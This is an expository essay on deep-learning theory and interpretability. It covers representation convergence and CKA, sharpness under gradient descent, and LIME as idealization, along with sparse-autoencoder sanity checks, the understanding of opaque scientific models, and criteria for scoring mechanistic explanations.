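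The other experiment is to train a model repeatedly on the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quanta model here and points out that repeated passes don't create new examples of rare skills. The amount of unique text therefore limits what a model can learn. Liu and Gore think learning depends mainly on the number of training steps, so repeated passes should continue to help as long as the text is good and varied enough. They don't say how much variety is enough, which makes their prediction harder to refute.

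### Measuring whether two networks agree

When two networks are trained separately, the tenth neuron in one need not correspond to the tenth neuron in the other, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs.

One way to compare two networks is to count the neighbours they share. Researchers give both networks the same 1,000 images, or the captions if a network is a language model. For each input, they list the ten others that each network places nearest to it. The score is the average fraction of the ten that appear on both lists. Two networks that arranged the inputs at random would score about 0.01.

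*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs. Researchers make a table *K* of how similar each pair is in one network and a table *M* for the other, subtract the averages, and calculate

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*M*ᵢⱼ²)

which is 1 if the tables are proportional. The methods can disagree. Suppose both networks place cats next to dogs and lorries next to vans, but only one of them places the vehicles far from the animals. The neighbours match and the overall distances don't.

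*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at its own task, the more the items it represented as similar matched those represented as similar by vision models trained without text. The highest scores between language and vision models were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, far above chance but far from full agreement.

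*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that network size alone can raise such scores. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Width can also inflate CKA. If two very wide networks scatter their inputs in random directions, nearly every pair of inputs is almost perpendicular in both networks, and the two tables look alike.

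To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one network, so that captions no longer matched their images, and measured how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which inputs they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers may itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that Huh's group based a strong claim of convergence on shared neighbours, which is one of the weakest forms of agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the surviving measures differ from the others in two ways: they use only nearby inputs, and they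 compare which inputs are neighbours instead of how far apart they are. Gröger's result therefore doesn't show which of these differences explains why the measures survived.

Shared neighbours seem to be the best-supported part of Huh's hypothesis, and a real regularity across very different networks. But the regularity isn't stringent, since the hypothesis gives no formula for how much agreement to expect from two models of a given size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

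*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. On a more modest reading, networks model whatever process generated their data, and they may share its accidental correlations too. Researchers could separate these readings by intervening on the data, training two networks on sets of images with different accidental correlations, such as different backgrounds for the same animals. The networks should still agree about the animals but not about the backgrounds. High agreement on ordinary data can't distinguish the two readings.

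### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a general theory, *learning mechanics*, that would cover both families of regularity. They aim to derive coarse statistics of the training process, internal representations, final weights and loss from a network's design, data, task and learning rule. The theory wouldn't track each weight, just as a theory of gases doesn't track each molecule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

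Only parts of the theory exist so far. One concerns the *step size* η, which determines how far the weights move at each training step, and the *sharpness*, which is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction from the current weights. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness usually rises and then stays near 2/η. In the simple case of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature *s*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*. If *s* is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In a real network, the curvature varies with the weights, and the overshooting pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

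With a step size of 0.02, the sharpness should therefore settle near 100, and with 0.01, near 200. Experimental results for three designs of image classifier match these predictions. The same short derivation covers all three designs without any fitted constants, and it predicts the effect of changing the step size. It passes both tests better than any scaling law does. But it covers only part of the phenomenon, since researchers can't yet explain why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The theory is also less complete for training on small random batches of data, which is how large language models are trained.

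Another result gives a rule for adjusting the step size and the initial weights as a network gets wider. The best step size shrinks with width under the usual settings but hardly changes under the adjusted ones, so engineers can find it on a small model, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a large one. The derivation assumes infinite width, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at practical widths.

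They say no framework can yet robustly predict scaling exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. They also list as an open problem the sense in which large models learn similar representations.

### Whether this is universality

Liu and Gore borrow the term "universality class" from physics, as do Cagnetta and colleagues. Both groups use it where some details don't matter, but they disagree about which ones. In Liu and Gore's class, the exponents are the same for a wide range of data. In the class that Cagnetta and colleagues describe, many network designs share an exponent whose value depends on the data.

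Physicists can settle that question for fluids by renormalization, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for trained language models. Liu and Gore give arguments for why certain details don't matter, but they derive them in simplified networks and then check whether the losses of real models fit.

The closest parallel to the physics may be a graph by Cagnetta and colleagues. They plotted how well a model predicts the next token from the previous *n*, for many values of *n*, as the training text grows. The curves are far apart, but rescaling them by the measured *g* and *b* brings them close to a single curve. Guggenheim's graph of liquids and vapours similarly put eight fluids on one curve, whereas this graph joins different context lengths within one collection of text. The parallel would be closer if several languages, or several kinds of network, fell on the same curve.

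It would also help to find where the class ends, as physicists did when they changed methane's exponent by confining it to a single layer. Cagnetta and colleagues expect much worse exponents from shallow networks than from deep ones, because shallow networks fail to learn even simple artificial grammars. In some artificial languages, networks that process every position in the same way can do better than the formula allows. These findings hint that depth and symmetry matter, but they come from toy data.

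Models may also behave alike because they have a common origin. Simon and colleagues compare the similarity of networks to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions. But related species also resemble each other because they inherit the same traits, and most language models are built from the same few recipes, with transformers, similar training methods and much of the same text from the web. Such models may share an exponent only because engineers copied methods that worked.

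Comparisons between deliberately different designs are therefore more useful than comparisons between many similar ones. Simon and colleagues describe two image generators, one built from transformers and the other from an older kind of network, that produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Shared training data can explain this match, but inherited design can't easily do so. To rule out shared data, researchers would have to train the two designs on separate sets of images and see whether the pictures still match.

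## What would count as understanding a learned model

A researcher can understand a network well for one purpose and hardly at all for another. According to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Carlos Zednik thinks that whether a network counts as a black box depends on the question a particular person is asking. At least four questions are worth distinguishing, and the small network that adds numbers modulo 113 gives a simple example of each.

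Given 50 and 80, the network outputs 17. Someone who asks *why it gave this output* wants to know what would have changed it. Replacing 80 with 81, for example, changes the output to 18. Interventionism handles this question. A good answer lets us predict the effects of changes that nobody tried while developing the answer, and it need not describe the network's internal workings.

Mechanists explain *how the network computes 17*, which is by turning the numbers into angles and adding the angles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Someone can know that this network adds, or even list every multiplication it performs, without knowing the algorithm. Evidence for a proposed algorithm comes from interventions on the intermediate steps, and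 it is strong only if those interventions also rule out rival algorithms.

*Why training produced such a network* is partly a causal question, which researchers can investigate by changing the data or the design and training again. Unification also has the most to offer here, because researchers can use a theory that covers many training runs to work out which of their features were bound to appear. The best evidence for such a theory is a successful prediction about a new run without any newly fitted constants. Researchers know that changing the design can make the network average its angles instead of adding them, but they can't yet explain why one run produced its particular five frequencies.

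To find out *what the network will do in new conditions*, researchers can run it on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. They can't run a language model on every possible input, so they have to extrapolate. A unificationist extrapolates because a regularity has held widely, while a mechanist does so because the same parts will still be operating. Either inference can fail, and researchers can find out whether it does only by testing the model in conditions unlike those in which they found the explanation.

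### When a false explanation is good enough

Many tools for explaining AI systems replace the network with something simpler. LIME, a widely used one from 2016, explains a single decision, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear equation to the results. The equation might be

score = 0.40 + 0.02 × (extra income) − 0.01 × (extra debt)

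with both amounts in thousands of dollars. If the bank lends at a score of 0.50, an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough.

The network doesn't compute a linear equation, and the equation sometimes disagrees with it. Critics conclude that LIME offers rationalizations and not explanations. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts and rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes how its target works and also gives wrong answers in some conditions. He looks for three signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake:

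- It makes the model simple enough for people to follow.
- It flags factors that make no difference. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that didn't affect the label.
- It suppresses some real causes so that people can concentrate on the ones they care about. LIME ignores drastic changes to an application because applicants are more likely to make small ones.

Fleisher treats these signs as fallible evidence. The simplified model must also predict well, and he admits that LIME and a similar tool called SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most.

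The signs don't settle which simplifications are acceptable. *SIDEs* (2024) describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres while deposits from farms travelled much further. People wanted to use the model to compare those two sources, but the assumption distorted the comparison by shifting blame from motorways to farms. The modellers later removed the assumption.

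Fleisher's argument therefore works well for LIME if the question is why the bank's network refused this loan. Anyone can check the equation by changing the income and running the network again. But the equation is false as an account of how the network computes its score.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with the question of how a network computes. They start from the hypothesis of superposition, that a network gives its many features overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. If **x** is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

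**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

plus a constant. Each **d** is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *z* says how strongly that feature is active. An encoder calculates the *z* values from **x** and sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimize

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (sum of the *z* values)

where λ is the price of activity.

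Suppose a layer has only two activations, currently (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could use the first two with strengths 3 and 4, which sum to 7, or the third alone with strength 5. Both options reproduce the activations exactly, but using the third feature alone incurs a smaller penalty. In one real model that Korznikov and colleagues studied, a layer has 2,304 activations and the autoencoder has 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 are active on average.

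The approximation is never perfect. Researchers usually report *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. It was 0.85 for a fully trained autoencoder in this study.

High explained variance doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

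They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some components at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions written by people or programs fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because one version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough for a direction at right angles to a true feature to get a good part of the way towards it. Still, the results show that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

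Another way to test autoencoders is to compare them with simpler methods on the same tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes to predict the answers from a language model's activations. Some probes used autoencoder features and others used the raw activations. For each task, a simulated practitioner chose the method that did best on validation data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The autoencoder probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

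These probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression in new conditions. One was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. It relied on eight features, including one that responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Using only the feature for living rooms raised the score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features' readable labels at least made this fault visible, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could usually provide similar insights.

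Better designs have made little difference. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new kind of autoencoder that beats earlier ones on a standard benchmark but improves only marginally on other autoencoders across the 113 tasks.

### Whether the missing part matters

By Fleisher's standard, an autoencoder could be a good idealization if what it leaves out of the activations makes no difference to the behaviour being explained. Explained variance can't establish this. For example, a layer might have two unrelated activations, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and an output that depends only on whether the second is positive. An autoencoder that reproduced only the first would explain about 99 percent of the variance (100/101) but miss everything that determines the output.

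An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by including features that describe the network's activations but not what the network does with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite evidence that some of the features an autoencoder uses may have little effect on the network's performance.

Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing the network's original activations with the autoencoder's approximation and measuring how much worse the network performs. This is a real intervention, but the average effect over ordinary text is a poor measure of the effect on rare behaviour. In the artificial data, the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 examples, so losing them hardly affected the average. Losing one would still matter a great deal if it were the feature that makes a model leak a password.

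A more direct test would keep the approximation fixed and replace only the leftover part with leftovers from other inputs. If the behaviour stayed the same, the leftover would be conditionally irrelevant to it in Woodward's sense. The result would hold only for that behaviour, since a leftover that makes no difference to a model's grammar may still affect whether it refuses a dangerous request. The probing results suggest that raw activations contain usable information that a small set of autoencoder features lacks, but they don't show whether the leftover affects behaviour, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

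### Learning from a model nobody understands

Scientists also use networks to study diseases, proteins and much else, and it isn't obvious that they need to understand the network to do so. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that their main limitation is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

She begins with a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours were of its own kind, and the board ended up segregated. This shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city, but showing that they did so in any actual city requires evidence about why people move. It makes no difference whether Schelling used coins or a computer, so a person can learn from the model without knowing how it was implemented.

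Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to melanoma, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes routinely, which suggests that elsewhere it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although it also picked up on grooming and pose. Sullivan concludes that the networks differ in how much understanding they provide because of the evidence linking each one to what it models, not because of their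 opacity.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this shows that links matter, which they accept, but not that opacity is harmless. They also doubt the comparison with Schelling, who chose his rules and could reason about them, whereas nobody can state the function a trained network computes except by pointing to the network. In their view, opaque networks can predict and suggest hypotheses, but explaining why something happens requires knowing why the network's predictions succeed. Researchers often don't know this. Experiments from 2017 showed that networks can memorize randomly shuffled image labels, so the ability to fit training data doesn't explain why the same kind of network does well on new images when trained on real labels.

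Their best argument is that the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate. A program trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. To find such an error, somebody has to know both that the program relies on asthma and what asthma does to patients. This seems right, and it means Sullivan's link often can't be established without looking inside the model. Her conclusion still holds where outside evidence is strong enough, as with moles, though in that case most of the explanation comes from dermatology.

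Understanding a network is different from using it to understand a subject. Discovering the circle algorithm taught researchers a lot about one network but nothing about addition. A doctor who learns from Deep Patient which records are associated with schizophrenia knows more about schizophrenia, but not about how the network works.

### How much of a network to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that researchers should stop trying to reduce large networks to mechanisms that people can grasp, because complex systems rarely allow it. They recommended starting with large-scale patterns of activation and working downwards only where that helps, just as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules.

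Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic research is reductionist, because on their pluralist view the lowest level has no special status. This is a good defence of studying mechanisms, but in making it they concede much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted. If a pattern across a whole layer can be part of a mechanism, the two sides disagree mainly about where to start.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues said they had turned from complete reverse engineering to specific safety problems, and would try simple methods first and measure progress on tasks with checkable results. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, had already argued that a method that really improves understanding should help with some task that is hard to fake.

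Others still aim to understand the complete mechanism. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing recent work in which researchers found smaller and more faithful circuits in networks whose weights are mostly zero. The general argument for continuing is that a practical test covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. A probe may detect lying in every test but fail when a new model lies in a different way, and knowing the mechanism might let researchers foresee that failure.

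That is a reason to want mechanisms, but it is not evidence that anyone can find them for a large model. Until somebody can show which details of a large network are safe to ignore, a practical test is the more reliable way to tell whether a method works today, even though a method may pass the test without explaining how the network computes.

### Scoring one explanation

Researchers who do seek mechanisms need a way to choose between competing ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two groups that analysed the same network and proposed incompatible mechanisms that had each seemed valid. They respond with a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Among explanations that meet their four conditions for mechanistic interpretability, they give most weight to simplicity, *fruitfulness* (success with new data), and being *hard to vary*, meaning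 that small alterations make the explanation worse.

They apply the list to a complete record of a network's arithmetic. The table gives their verdicts on such a record next to an assessment of the circle algorithm, which is based on experiments by Nanda's earlier group and on later experiments.

| Virtue | Complete record | Circle algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact | About 95 percent of the variance in scores |
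| Falsifiability | Yes | Yes: removing five frequencies should ruin performance, and does |
| Simplicity | No | Yes: five frequencies and a few identities replace over 200,000 weights |
| Fruitfulness | No | Yes: it revealed gradual progress before the network's sudden improvement |
| Hard to vary | No: most weights can change slightly without effect | Mostly: the frequencies are fixed, but their relative strengths are fitted |
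| Unification | No: it treats each input separately | One procedure for all 12,769 sums, but not for every network that adds |
| Appeal to laws | No | No: no law says which frequencies training will choose |

The circle algorithm is the better explanation even though it is less accurate. It also shows why we have to judge whether an explanation is "hard to vary" against the network itself and not only its answers. If we replaced frequency 14, one of the five, with 15, the algorithm would still give 17 for 50 + 80, but it would give the wrong scores for this network.

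Simplicity is harder to measure than the table suggests. Counting active features gives the same total whether an autoencoder has one feature for all cities or a thousand for particular cities, since one is active either way. Counting the bits needed to specify the active feature separates the two cases, because picking one feature out of a thousand takes about ten bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer counting bits, partly because it discourages researchers from splitting features endlessly.

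More strangely, their formula for unification gives a score of zero to any explanation that correctly predicts every answer with certainty, whether it is a huge table of sums or a single rule for addition. The formula compares the joint probability that an explanation assigns to the data with the product of the probabilities it assigns to each item, and when every prediction is certain, both are 1. Suppose instead that an explanation says only that ten outputs will be all "yes" or all "no", with equal chances. If all ten are "yes", the joint probability is ½ and the product is (½)¹⁰, so the explanation scores nine bits. The rule's shorter length distinguishes it from the table, as Wilkenfeld's account of compression would suggest.

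Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most promising way to test accuracy and simplicity together is *compact proofs*. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network performs at least at a certain level, then measure how strong that guarantee is and how much computation it takes to check. Running the addition network on every pair gives a perfect guarantee but takes 12,769 runs. A good explanation should give a nearly as strong guarantee with less computation. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees this way for much larger models.
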